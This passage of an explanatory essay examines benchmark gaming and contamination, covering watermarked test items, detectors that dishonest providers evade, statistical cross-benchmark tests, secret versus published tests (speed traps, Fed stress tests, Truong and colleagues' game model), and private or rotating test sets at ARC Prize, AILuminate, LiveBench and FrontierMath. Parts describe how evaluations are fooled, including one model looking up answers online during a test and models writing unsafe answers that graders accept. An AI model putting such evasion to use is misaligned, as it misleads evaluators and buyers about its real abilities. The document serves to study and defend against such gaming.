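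An auditor can build a watermark into the questions themselves. In one simple design, the auditor writes two equally good wordings of each item, publishes one chosen by coin toss and keeps the other secret. A model that has never seen the test should prefer the published wording about half the time. If it prefers that wording on 560 of 1,000 items, that is 3.8 standard errors above the expected 500. Because the choice was random, a difference in style between the two sets can't explain the result. The auditor must plan the watermark before release, so this method can't help with benchmarks that are already public. Rewording the items may also remove the watermark.

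All these methods work best against a provider that isn't trying to hide anything. In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024), Dekoninck and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider could raise its benchmark scores substantially while escaping the detectors of the time. According to Anand, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that newer detectors did little better than chance on some contaminated models. A positive result can be strong evidence of tuning, but a negative result is weak evidence against it when the provider has the skill and motive to conceal what it did.

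### Patterns across many benchmarks

If developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise, those models should look better on advertised benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this with a statistical model that puts 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It predicts each score as

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

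Ho and colleagues looked for gaming by comparing nine benchmarks that developers optimise for with ten that they don't. They counted a benchmark as optimised for if any of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They used only benchmarks created since 2024, because the ones without reported scores tended to be newer and harder. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from each group, and included one benchmark in both groups to put the estimates on a common scale.

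Measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimised group. Leading models gain about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals two to three months of progress. To see whether chance could explain it, the researchers divided the benchmarks at random many times and measured the gap each time. On average, 22% of random divisions produced a gap at least as large, so the result is not statistically significant. That share ranged from 10% to 37%, depending on which benchmark the groups shared.

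It isn't strong evidence against gaming either, because the comparison could detect only a large effect. The 22% figure implies that chance typically moves the gap by 0.10 to 0.15 units. The comparison would therefore have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of roughly 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress.

The average can also hide clear individual cases. If one model in ten gained 0.6 units from gaming and the rest gained nothing, the average gap would be only 0.06. The date limit excludes GSM8K and MMLU, where the evidence of tuning is strongest. The split between the two groups is also imprecise, since a developer may tune for a benchmark without reporting a score, or report a score on one it never tuned for.

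The formula also can't reveal gaming that raises every model's score by the same amount. The scores look exactly as they would if the benchmark were easier, so the fit lowers the difficulty estimate D instead of showing the inflation. The comparison therefore mainly detects gaming that helps some models more than others. The ImageNet replication could not detect a shared gain either.

A score that differs from the prediction can have more than one explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code. But a model that had memorised the answers to SWE-bench Verified would also do better than predicted on it.

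### What the findings support together

A fresh test measures how much a model's score is inflated, while recitation and similar traces show that the model was exposed to the original test. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence by calculating how much probability each model assigned to GSM8K's text. Models that assigned more tended to have larger score drops on GSM1k, the fresh test, but the relationship was loose, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 is perfect agreement).

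One exception was Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, which had one of the largest drops but assigned GSM8K's text a fairly low probability. The researchers suspect that its training, which used a reward model built on synthetic data, gave it information about the solutions without the problems themselves. The Llemma models were exceptions in the other direction, with high probabilities but almost no drop. Their developers had published the training data and found a few GSM8K problems in it, which evidently did little to raise their scores.

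| | Clear traces of the test items | No traces found |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap remains after allowing for difficulty** | Exposure probably raised the score | Practice on near-copies, choosing versions by their scores, or exposure that the detectors missed |
| **Little or no gap** | Exposure had little effect, or the fresh test shares the weakness | No sign of tuning, but no proof of clean training |

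The top left corner is the strongest position an outside investigator can reach, but it doesn't show whether the provider knew. Suppose a base model recites nearly all of HumanEval. Its developer might have downloaded a large collection of public code that included the test file, which a filter then missed. Or an engineer might have added the file the week after a disappointing result. The model would write the same text either way. As with scores inflated by shortcuts, only the provider's own records could show who added the file and when.

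Records can also reveal tuning that produces no suspicious score. *Gaperon* (2025) reports on a family of English and French models, including one version that its developers deliberately trained on benchmark test sets. That version's average score caught up with those of leading models of its kind but didn't go far beyond them and was well short of perfect, so the scores alone gave no reason to single it out.

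A developer can also search its own training data for test items, remove those items from the test and recalculate the score. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a family of small models, reports that doing this changed scores by less than 2.5 points on most benchmarks. Outsiders can't confirm that without the data. The check also doesn't measure the effect of reworded items that the search missed, because they stay in the "clean" part of the test and raise its score too.

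Training records don't show how many points a system gained from training on test items. Measuring that takes a fresh test or a second training run without the items. The records may also miss exposure that happened before they began. When a company builds on another developer's model, its own records can be complete and accurate and contain no test items, even if the original model was trained on them. This could be the case for DeepSeek's R1-Distill models.

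## When hiding the questions makes a better test

Gaming is hard to prove after the fact, so an auditor may prefer to prevent it by hiding the questions. The argument for secrecy has three premises:

1. The auditor can test only part of what matters.
2. The provider knows which part.
3. The provider has limited time and money.

A provider that gains from a high result will then move its effort to the tested part and neglect the rest.

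In an invented example, a provider has 100 working days to improve a model in English, French, Swahili and Yoruba, which are equally important. The score in each language is 10 times the square root of the days spent on it, so the first days help most. Spending 25 days on each language gives a score of 50 in all four. If the auditor announces that it will test only English and French, the provider can maximize its published score by spending 50 days on each of those and none on the others. The published score rises to 71, but the average over all four languages falls to 35.

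Secrecy removes the second premise, but sometimes it isn't needed because one of the other premises is false. For example, an auditor that can test all four languages loses nothing by announcing them. If work on English also improved Swahili, users would lose less from the provider's choice of which language to work on.

What the auditor hides also matters. A private test set usually keeps the items secret but not the subject or the format. That prevents a provider from training on the items, but here the model would still score 71 on secret questions in English and French, because it really has improved in those languages. To protect performance in Swahili, the auditor has to hide which languages it will test.

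### Speed traps and exam syllabuses

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compared exams to speed traps. On a 100-mile road, speeding might be worth $15 a mile to a driver, with a $200 fine and ten patrols that each watch one mile. If drivers don't know where the patrols are, each mile of speeding carries a 10% risk of a fine, an expected cost of $20, so they obey the limit everywhere. If the police publish the locations, drivers slow down for those ten miles and speed for the other 90.

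If there are only five patrols and their locations are secret, the expected fine falls to $10 a mile and drivers speed everywhere. If the police publish the locations, drivers at least obey on those five miles. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, gives the general condition: secrecy works better if there are many patrols, or if the fine is large compared with what drivers gain by speeding.

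Learning a topic takes effort, much as driving slowly takes time. Students who learn easily will study everything if any of it might be on the exam, but those who find learning hard may give up when the syllabus is vague, so they learn more when the teacher tells them what the exam covers. Lazear therefore recommends clearly defined tests for younger children and vaguer ones for advanced students.

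The same reasoning applies to an AI provider. Suppose an auditor can test 5 of 50 languages, and each failure in a tested language costs the provider $1 million in lost sales. If the auditor picks the five at random and hides its choice, each language has a 10% chance of being on the test. The provider will therefore fix a language only if that costs less than $100,000.

The auditor can also choose a policy between full secrecy and full disclosure, such as publishing a list of 16 languages and hiding which five it will test. Each listed language then has a 31% chance of being tested, and is worth fixing for up to $312,500. The table shows how many languages the provider fixes under each policy.

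| Cost of fixing one language | Five hidden among all 50 | Five announced | Five hidden among 16 announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 50 | 5 | 16 |
| $300,000 | 0 | 5 | 16 |

Full secrecy is the best policy if fixes are cheap and the worst if they are expensive. Publishing the list of 16 languages works better than announcing the five at both of these costs, but not at every cost. If a fix costs $500,000, the provider fixes all five languages when they are announced, but fixes none when the list of 16 is published. An auditor therefore needs at least a rough idea of the provider's costs to choose a policy.

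Police can concentrate their effort in time as well as in space. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) showed that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional intense surveillance at random times, rather than the same light coverage every day.

### Hiding how much each task counts

An auditor can also publish every task and hide how much each will count. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a worker who has two tasks and knows which is easier, while the employer does not. If the employer publishes the pay scheme, the worker has a reason to concentrate on the easier task. An opaque scheme leaves the worker unsure which task will earn more.

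Suppose a provider has 100 days to spend on English and Swahili. A day's work adds 1.1 points in English but 1 in Swahili. If every point is worth $2,000, the provider earns $220,000 by working only on English and $210,000 by dividing its time equally, so it ignores Swahili. Now suppose the auditor will pay $3,000 a point for one language and $1,000 for the other, and hides which is which.

| | English pays more | Swahili pays more | Average |
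|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 days on English | $330,000 | $110,000 | $220,000 |
| 50 days on each | $215,000 | $205,000 | $210,000 |

A provider that cares only about average earnings still works only on English. One that dislikes risk will probably accept earning $10,000 less on average to avoid the chance of earning only $110,000. In this model, secrecy therefore works because the provider dislikes risk. But opaque schemes also impose more risk on the worker. Ederer and colleagues identify conditions in which opaque schemes still do better than transparent ones, and even remove the whole cost of the worker's private knowledge.

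### A game in which neither side knows every task

In these examples, both sides know the full list of things that matter. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study a harder case in which each side knows only some of them. F is the set of all relevant tasks, and each task has an importance, μ, such as how often people need it. A model's value to society is its average score over F, weighted by importance. The auditor has tests for only part of F. The provider may know of other tasks, such as safety problems it found in private testing.

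The game has three steps:

1. The auditor announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score.
2. The provider chooses a model.
3. The auditor makes any random choices and publishes the score.

The provider wants a high score, and the auditor wants a model that is valuable to society.

The first theorem shows that if the auditor's tests leave out any part of F, no fixed, published test can guarantee the best model for society. For every such test, the provider's best choice is the wrong one under some set of tasks and importances. The proof adds a very important task that the tests leave out and on which a different model does best.

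This means a fixed test fails in some cases, but not all. It may do well if the tasks it leaves out improve along with the ones it includes. The theorem also doesn't show that a random test would do better, because a provider that has never thought of the missing task will neglect it under either kind of test.

Under the proposed alternative, the auditor waits until the provider has chosen its model, then draws one task at random from those it holds and uses the model's score on that task as the whole result. The provider doesn't know which tasks the auditor holds, so it chooses the model with the best expected score given its own beliefs. In the four-language example, a provider that thinks all four languages are equally likely to be tested will spend 25 days on each, even if the auditor has no Swahili or Yoruba test. The auditor benefits because the provider overestimates what the auditor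 can test.

The result depends on how closely the provider's beliefs match what matters. Truong and colleagues prove that

loss to society ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π),

where π is the provider's belief about how likely each task is to appear. B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between μ and π. It is the share of its belief that the provider has placed on the wrong tasks.

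Suppose the provider gives English and French a 30% chance each and the other two languages 20% each, when all four should get 25%. TV is then 0.1. Scores run from 0 to 100, so B is 100 points and the upper bound on society's loss is 40 points. The actual loss is about 1 point, because the provider still spends about 15 days on each of the two less likely languages.

The bound is therefore very loose. A slightly tighter version of the proof halves it to 2B × TV, which is still far above the real loss here. The original bound also becomes useless once TV reaches 0.25, because it then allows a loss of B, and no choice of model could lose more than that.

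### What each round gives away

A score from a single task is a poor guide for buyers. If a model passes half of all tasks, a one-task test has a standard error of 50 percentage points. The error falls to 25 points with four tasks and 5 points with 100. The standard error is about σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's scores across tasks and k is the number of tasks. An auditor therefore wants to draw many tasks, but the provider learns more about what the audit tests from every task the auditor reveals.

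Truong and colleagues model a provider that starts with the right beliefs and then learns from the tasks revealed in each round. The auditor's tests cover only part of F, so the more the provider learns about them, the more it specialises. After m revealed tasks, it gives a weight of m/(m + |F|) to what it has seen and the rest to its original beliefs, where |F| is the number of tasks in F. The loss to society is then at most

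4B × m/(m + |F|).

The table works this out for 400 relevant tasks when the auditor reveals four in each round.

| Rounds | Tasks revealed | Weight on what the provider has seen | Largest possible loss under the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1% | 0.04B |
| 10 | 40 | 9% | 0.36B |
| 25 | 100 | 20% | 0.80B |
| 33 | 132 | 25% | 0.99B |

The loss can't exceed B, so the bound gives no information once the auditor has revealed about 133 tasks. Revealing one task per round instead of four would lower the ten-round figure from 0.36B to 0.10B.

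The calculation also assumes that the provider changes its beliefs slowly, giving its original beliefs as much weight as 400 observed tasks. If they had the weight of only 40, the provider's observations would count for as much as its original beliefs after ten rounds, and the bound would already be useless.

An auditor that kept the tasks secret after scoring should give away less about the test. The scores would still leak some information, and Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm limits that leak.

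### Finding what the test has missed

Secrecy therefore only delays specialisation, and the auditor has to use that time to find the tasks it has missed. In Truong and colleagues' model, the auditor finds one gap each round and is more likely to find a larger one. It then moves a share ρ of its testing to tasks near that gap. User complaints could reveal gaps in this way if people come across tasks at random and complain more about worse failures. An auditor can also review its coverage by language or type of reasoning, or check whether the ranking of models changes when it uses different subsets of its tests.

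If ρ is 0.1, each round removes a tenth of what remains of the original mismatch between the test and what matters. About 35% of the mismatch is left after 10 rounds and 12% after 20. The auditor corrects each gap only roughly, which adds an error that doesn't fade.

Correction also makes the provider's observations go out of date, so an auditor that corrects quickly can afford to reveal more tasks. To find the best number per round, the researchers add the variance of the score to a bound on the long-run misalignment, which is the loss that comes from the provider learning the test:

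L(k) = σ²/k + k/(ρ|F| + k).

As long as ρ|F| is greater than σ², the total is smallest at

k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ).

With 400 tasks, a correction rate of 0.1 and score noise of 0.5, this gives 0.5 × 40 / (6.32 − 0.5), or about 3.4 tasks per round. The total loss is 0.15 with three or four tasks, compared with 0.27 with one and 0.44 with 30. If the auditor corrects so slowly that ρ|F| is below σ², the added noise outweighs the benefit of secrecy, and the auditor should use as many tasks as it can.

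An auditor shouldn't take 3.4 literally. With so few tasks, the standard error is 27 percentage points, too large to rank most models. The formula also weights variance and misalignment equally and leaves out the factor 4B from the earlier bounds. Restoring that factor, with B = 1, lowers the best number of tasks to about 1.6.

Correction may also be much slower than 0.1 per round. The benchmark project HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere were producing hundreds a year. If each benchmark counts as one of 400 tasks and a round lasts a year, HELM's correction rate is about 0.01 per round.

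### A simulation built from MMLU-Pro

Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. They used a statistical model of 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions to describe each question as a mix of eight underlying skills. The simulation had 400 tasks. The auditor knew about only four of the skills and had the 90 tasks that required no other skills. The provider had a fixed amount of ability to divide among the skills, so improving one left less for the rest.

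The first simulation used a single test. When the auditor published its tasks, the provider's model fell well short of the model that would be best for society. Publishing more tasks didn't help, because they all needed the same four skills. When the auditor drew a task at random, the provider came close to the best possible model if it knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks of its own to learn from. A provider with only one of these advantages gained much less.

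The researchers then ran 200 rounds. Without correction, misalignment kept growing, and it grew faster when the auditor revealed more tasks per round. With correction, it rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and rarely updating the test. The researchers say many benchmarks work this way by default. Total misalignment under these conditions was roughly 90 times as high as with the best combinations.

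The formula for the best number of tasks did less well. It gave 9.7 tasks per round at a correction rate of 0.01 and 11.5 at a rate of 0.1, while the best numbers in the simulation were 3 and 34. Truong and colleagues call the formula serviceable, and at the faster rate many numbers did almost equally well. But the formula greatly underestimated how much more an auditor could reveal by correcting faster.

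The simulated provider followed the theory's assumptions, and no real provider took part. The simulation therefore supports the mathematics but provides no evidence of how companies respond to hidden tests.

### What the provider has to believe

In this theory, secrecy works only if the provider believes that tasks outside the auditor's collection might come up. If the provider is sure that the auditor can test only English and French, it spends 50 days on each even when the draw is hidden, just as it did when the auditor announced the languages.

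A provider may soon become sure that an auditor has no tests in Swahili or Yoruba. If all four languages were equally likely, the chance that ten single-language tests in a row would miss both is 1 in 1,024. An auditor that is bluffing about having tests in those languages can't keep it up for long unless it writes some. Providers can also find out what an auditor tests from its job advertisements, publications or former staff.

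A provider that believes in too many tasks prepares for rare and unimportant ones, which leaves less time for the common ones. This counts towards TV in the same way as neglect.

The theory also assumes that the provider is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average score. Many providers care more about coming first. Suppose a rival scores 60 in each of the four languages, and the auditor will test one language at random. A provider that spends 25 days on each language scores 50 in whichever one is tested and always loses. If it spends 50 days on each of two languages, it scores 71 in those and beats the rival half the time. So a provider that wants to come first will neglect two languages even when the auditor hides the choice, and its average over all four is 35 again.

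A provider that dislikes risk would instead spread its effort more evenly, as in Ederer and colleagues' model. Whether secrecy helps therefore depends partly on how buyers and regulators use the result. A test that every competent provider can pass gives providers less reason to gamble than a leaderboard on which only first place brings publicity.

### The dispute over bank stress tests

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, recently gave up much of the secrecy around one of its most important tests. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, Congress required it to check whether large banks have enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, to survive a severe recession. The Fed publishes a hypothetical scenario by mid-February, including a path for unemployment. It then uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses and revenue in that scenario, and publishes the results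 in June. For years the Fed published the scenario but kept much of the modelling secret, so banks didn't know exactly how they would be assessed.

Since 2020 the results have helped set each large bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold. The buffer consists mainly of the drop in the bank's capital ratio from the start of the test to its lowest point, plus a year of planned dividends. The ratio is the bank's capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets counted more heavily. If a bank has $1 trillion of assets weighted this way, its ratio falls from 12% to 9%, and its planned dividends equal 0.5% of those assets, its buffer is 3.5%, or $35 billion. An error of half a percentage point in the Fed's models would change the buffer by $5 billion.

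The economists Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, identify dangers both in publishing the Fed's stress-test models and in keeping them secret. Publishing them leads banks to game the test. Suppose the Fed assumes a 6% loss on every office loan, but half of these loans would actually lose 3% and the other half 9%. A bank that has read the models can load its portfolio with the riskier half, which probably pay more interest, without doing worse on the test.

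Secrecy can make banks too cautious. A bank that can't see the Fed's models may refuse loans that would benefit the economy, for fear that the Fed will assume large losses on them. Leitner and Williams show that the regulator could solve this by making the test easier. But some disclosure may still be best, for example if banks have a high appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls aren't very costly.

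The Fed had already moved partway from secrecy to disclosure. According to *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a blog post about the same research, it gave only a broad description of its stress-test models until 2018. Under rules that took effect in 2019, it published more about certain equations and key variables and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios.

That didn't satisfy the banking industry, which sued in December 2024. In a statement quoted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, the plaintiffs said the secret test violated due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules.

 

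In the same month, the Fed announced that it would propose major changes. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed publishing full documentation of the models every year and letting the public comment on each year's scenarios and on any important change to the models. The Fed released the documentation for the 2026 test alongside the proposal, so banks could study the models before the Board voted on a final rule.

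The Fed mostly reused its 2025 models for the 2026 stress test while it reviewed the comments (Federal Reserve, *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology*, 2026). It also kept existing buffers until 2027 (Bloomberg, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026). The Board approved the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026).

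The final rules are largely the same as the proposals, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. They set the models for the 2027 test. From 2028, the Fed will base each bank's buffer on the average of its two latest results. Banks with large trading portfolios will face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will use the one that causes the larger loss. That should make it harder for a bank to arrange its portfolio around a single shock.

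Supporters of disclosure argue that it will make the models more accurate as well as fairer. According to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, Stephen Miran, then a Fed governor, wrote that the test had not faced the rigorous scrutiny that disclosure and public comment would bring. Kupiec similarly argues in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that outsiders cannot verify how accurate regulators' models are while the models stay confidential. The Fed also expects banks to plan their lending better once they know how much capital each line of business requires.

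Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, called the old framework "opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*). But publishing the models may contribute little to predictability, and the Fed could have averaged each bank's results over two years while keeping the models secret. TNOnline reports that the Fed expects the reforms to cut year-to-year changes in capital requirements by about half. Averaging alone would do that if a bank's results varied independently from year to year, because consecutive two-year averages share one of their two tests.

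Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the reforms, said they would significantly weaken the test and the banks' resilience. He feared that the country would come to rely on a test that lacked credibility and could no longer show whether the largest banks had enough capital.

The fairness argument is strong here because the Fed was hiding the standard itself. Equations that a bank couldn't read or challenge could raise or lower the capital it had to hold by billions of dollars. Speed traps are much less of a problem because drivers know the limit, even if they don't know where the police are. An auditor of AI systems can likewise publish what counts as a failure and every language it may test, and hide only which languages it will draw. A secret standard would be hardest to defend when the result decides whether a system can be sold.

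This compromise gives up part of what Truong and colleagues hope to gain from secrecy. Once the auditor publishes a complete list, the provider has no reason to work on anything outside it, including problems that only the provider knows about. The auditor would have to keep adding problems to the list as it discovers them.

It is too early to know how much gaming the Fed's disclosure will cause. One warning sign would be banks moving into loans whose losses the published models underestimate. Researchers could look for this by comparing banks' portfolios before and after October 2025, though interest rates and other rules also affect what banks hold.

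## Private and rotating test sets in practice

ARC Prize is a nonprofit that runs competitions and a leaderboard for AI reasoning. In its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Between 2020 and 2024, organisers scored entrants in four competitions on the same 100 secret tasks and disclosed roughly 10,000 scores, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark's next version.

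Secret questions can become less reliable in this way even if nobody leaks them. Blum and Hardt's coin-toss attack wouldn't work here, because a random grid is almost never right, but entrants could still keep whatever changes raised their scores. If a program truly solves 40% of such tasks, its score on 100 of them varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The best of 100 equally good versions would then score about 12 points too high, or less if the versions tend to fail on the same tasks.

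### Three levels of secrecy at ARC Prize

ARC Prize now divides its tasks into three sets. Anyone can read the public set. Staff use the semi-private set to test commercial models, which means sending the tasks to the providers' servers. Very few people have access to the private set, which determines the competition results. Entrants upload a program to Kaggle, which runs it without internet access so that it can't send the tasks to anyone. In ARC-AGI-2, each of the two hidden sets has 120 tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, explains that ARC Prize publishes top scores only for the hidden sets.

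The 2025 competition also used different test sets for feedback and judging. ARC Prize showed entrants their scores on the semi-private set during the contest, then awarded prizes based on their scores on the private set. Fitting a program to the semi-private tasks would have done little to help an entrant win.

When ARC Prize opened its leaderboard to commercial models in 2024, it published percentage scores on both public and semi-private tasks in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*.

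| System | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's system | 42 | 43 |
| icecuber (2020 competition winner) | 39 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 | 21 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8 | 4.5 |

Part of each drop may come from harder tasks rather than gaming, since *ARC-AGI-2* reports that the public tasks were generally easier than the private ones. But Greenblatt's system didn't drop at all, which suggests that difficulty can't explain all of icecuber's 22-point drop.

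ARC Prize also tracks the difference over time and treats narrowing as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks are leaking. Suppose the best model scores 60% on public tasks and 40% on semi-private ones, and a year later the best scores are 85% and 83%. The semi-private tasks may have leaked, or the newer model may really be better at both. The private set could help settle this for a model with downloadable weights, which ARC Prize can run offline on both the semi-private and private sets. If the two sets are equally hard, a much higher semi-private score would point to a leak. ARC Prize can't run this test on a closed model without also sending the private tasks to the provider.

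ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles of earlier versions with short interactive games. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes reversing that balance. The public games show the format but deliberately leave out many of the mechanics in the hidden ones. This makes it harder to train on the test task, but a lower score on the hidden games than on the public ones is no longer evidence of gaming, because the two sets don't follow the same specification.

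### Asking a closed model secret questions

If a provider keeps its model's weights secret, auditors have to send it every question they ask. The oblivious protocol for lending audits hides which answers count, but the provider still sees the questions.

Most auditors therefore rely on promises from the model's provider. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of privacy protection for AI agents that operate computer screens, sets out unusually detailed rules. The provider must agree to use the private items only for the requested evaluation, to keep nothing beyond the temporary logs needed to run the service, and not to train on the items or let staff inspect them. If it can't give an adequate guarantee, the researchers say nobody should run the private test on its model. They also fix the data version, prompts, grader and settings in advance, so that a provider can't ask for a more favourable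 setup after a bad result.

An auditor usually cannot check that a provider deleted its logs, so the cautious assumption is that the provider keeps every question it receives. Testing a second model from the same company then requires new questions, even if other companies have never seen the old ones.

### Practice prompts and hidden prompts

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a safety benchmark for chatbots called AILuminate. It has 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. Developers can practise on half of them, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official tests. In those tests, AI graders decide which of the system's answers are unsafe, and the system receives one of five grades. Because the grades are so coarse, the provider learns little that it could use to tune the system, much as the Ladder limits what a participant learns from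 each score.

With 12,000 prompts in each half, it would be easy to detect whether a system had memorised the practice prompts. If a system answered 1% of the practice prompts unsafely and 2% of the hidden ones, the difference would be more than six standard errors.

The comparison would not reveal a system that had learned to handle only this style of prompt. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on near-copies of half a benchmark, its score rose about as much on the unseen half. Two halves written to the same instructions are likely to miss the same problems, so an auditor would also need prompts from writers with no connection to AILuminate. Even with hidden prompts, a model could still pass if it has learned to write unsafe answers that the graders accept.

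### Replacing the questions

The team behind LiveBench, a general benchmark for language models, replaces its questions instead of trying to keep them secret permanently. The team writes questions from recent material, such as maths competitions, research papers and news articles, and a program can check the answers. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes LiveBench as a test that one research team updates monthly and makes public after evaluation, and rates its resistance to contamination as partial.

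Gradual replacement leaves old questions in use. Suppose a test replaces a sixth of its questions each month, and a provider's model has memorised January's version but would otherwise solve 60%. In February, five-sixths of the questions are unchanged, so the model scores 93%. It still scores 80% in April and doesn't fall to 60% until July. Replacing every question each month would prevent this, but the test's developers would have to write six times as many questions. Even then, providers could still train their models on the test task if the new questions kept a familiar format.

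SWE-rebench, a leaderboard from the cloud company Nebius, uses fresh questions to test programming. Its software collects recent bug reports and their fixes from public projects, rebuilds each project as it was before the fix, and checks that the project's tests fail without the fix and pass with it. The leaderboard marks a result as possibly contaminated if the tasks are older than the model.

The repairs are public, so the test is protected only if they are newer than the model's training data. Even then, the protection fails if the model can look up the answer online during the test, as Poolside's model did. The model may also know the rest of the project's code well from training, an advantage it won't have on a customer's private code.

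Automatic collection makes tasks easy to add, but fewer people check them, and SWE-bench Verified had many broken tests even after human review. Using only recent tasks also limits the size of the test. If a month yields 50 usable tasks, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a monthly ranking of similar models is mostly noise.

### Whether private tests last longer

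In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language model benchmarks to find out why some saturate, meaning they stop distinguishing between the best models. They found no meaningful difference in how fast public and private benchmarks saturated, although they had expected public ones to saturate faster.

Their saturation index compares the spread of the top scores with the uncertainty in them. If s₁ is the highest score and s₅ the fifth highest,

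R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²),

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is close to 1 when the top five models are nearly tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. On LiveBench, the top five were within 1.09 points of one another and the standard error was 10.28 points. R is therefore 0.106 and the index is 0.99, even though the best model scored only about 79%.

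That standard error is large because the researchers put the square root of the number of questions into the formula, instead of the number itself, to keep test size from dominating the index. LiveBench's 1,000 questions therefore count as about 32. With the usual formula, LiveBench's index would fall to 0.70, and the index for LiveCodeBench, which collects recent programming contest problems, would fall from 0.77 to almost zero. The researchers classify benchmarks with an index of 0.7 or higher as highly saturated, so the choice of formula affects which benchmarks they put in that category.

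By their measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. The comparison by secrecy covered 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones, although another passage gives the numbers as 52 and 8. If the index has a standard deviation of 0.35 across benchmarks, a comparison of 56 with 4 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.5, half the scale. Secrecy could therefore have a large effect that this study would probably miss. The private benchmarks may also differ from the public ones in other ways, and the researchers' regression couldn't separate those differences from secrecy with so few cases.

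A bigger problem with using the result as evidence about gaming is that saturation and gaming are different things. Five honest developers can reach the same score on a secret test because their models are equally good. Gaming can even make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose the top five models score 80, 80, 80, 79 and 79 on a test of 400 questions, which gives an index of 0.99. If one developer then trains on the test and its model rises from 80 to 95, the spread becomes 16 points and the index drops to 0.09.

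The study gives little reason to publish test questions, but it suggests that hiding them won't keep a benchmark useful indefinitely. The most consistent predictors of saturation were age and having few questions, though the effect of age was modest. Saturation affected 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger, regularly updated tests that include rotating hidden subsets.

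### Errors that outsiders can't see

Keeping test questions private also makes mistakes in them harder to find. Epoch AI kept nearly all of FrontierMath's problems secret, so outsiders had no practical way to find errors in them. Developers had been quoting FrontierMath scores since late 2024. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Public tests can be just as faulty, as SWE-bench Verified was, but anyone who doubts a public question can check it. On a secret test, a wrong answer key lowers the scores of models that answer correctly, without outsiders noticing. If the key is wrong for 10% of problems, a model that solves every problem scores 90%.

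A test owner who finds errors in the answer key can check old results for models that gave the same wrong answers. If the answers are long numbers, a model that matches several of the errors has probably seen the key. The owner would first have to rule out natural mistakes that both the problem's author and the model could have made.

A test's owner can check secret questions without publishing them. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize recruited members of the public with no special training, gave each task to between two and ten of them, and kept only tasks that at least two had solved. This is much harder for FrontierMath, because few people can solve its problems and each problem may take them hours or days. Publishing retired questions also lets outsiders find errors, but only after people have relied on the scores.

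### Trusting the owner of the test

When a test is secret, readers have to trust its owner. The FrontierMath funding case showed that they may know little about the owner's obligations.

OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems from Epoch AI, in the undisclosed deal that Branford and Kraft criticise. In January 2025, after criticism, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

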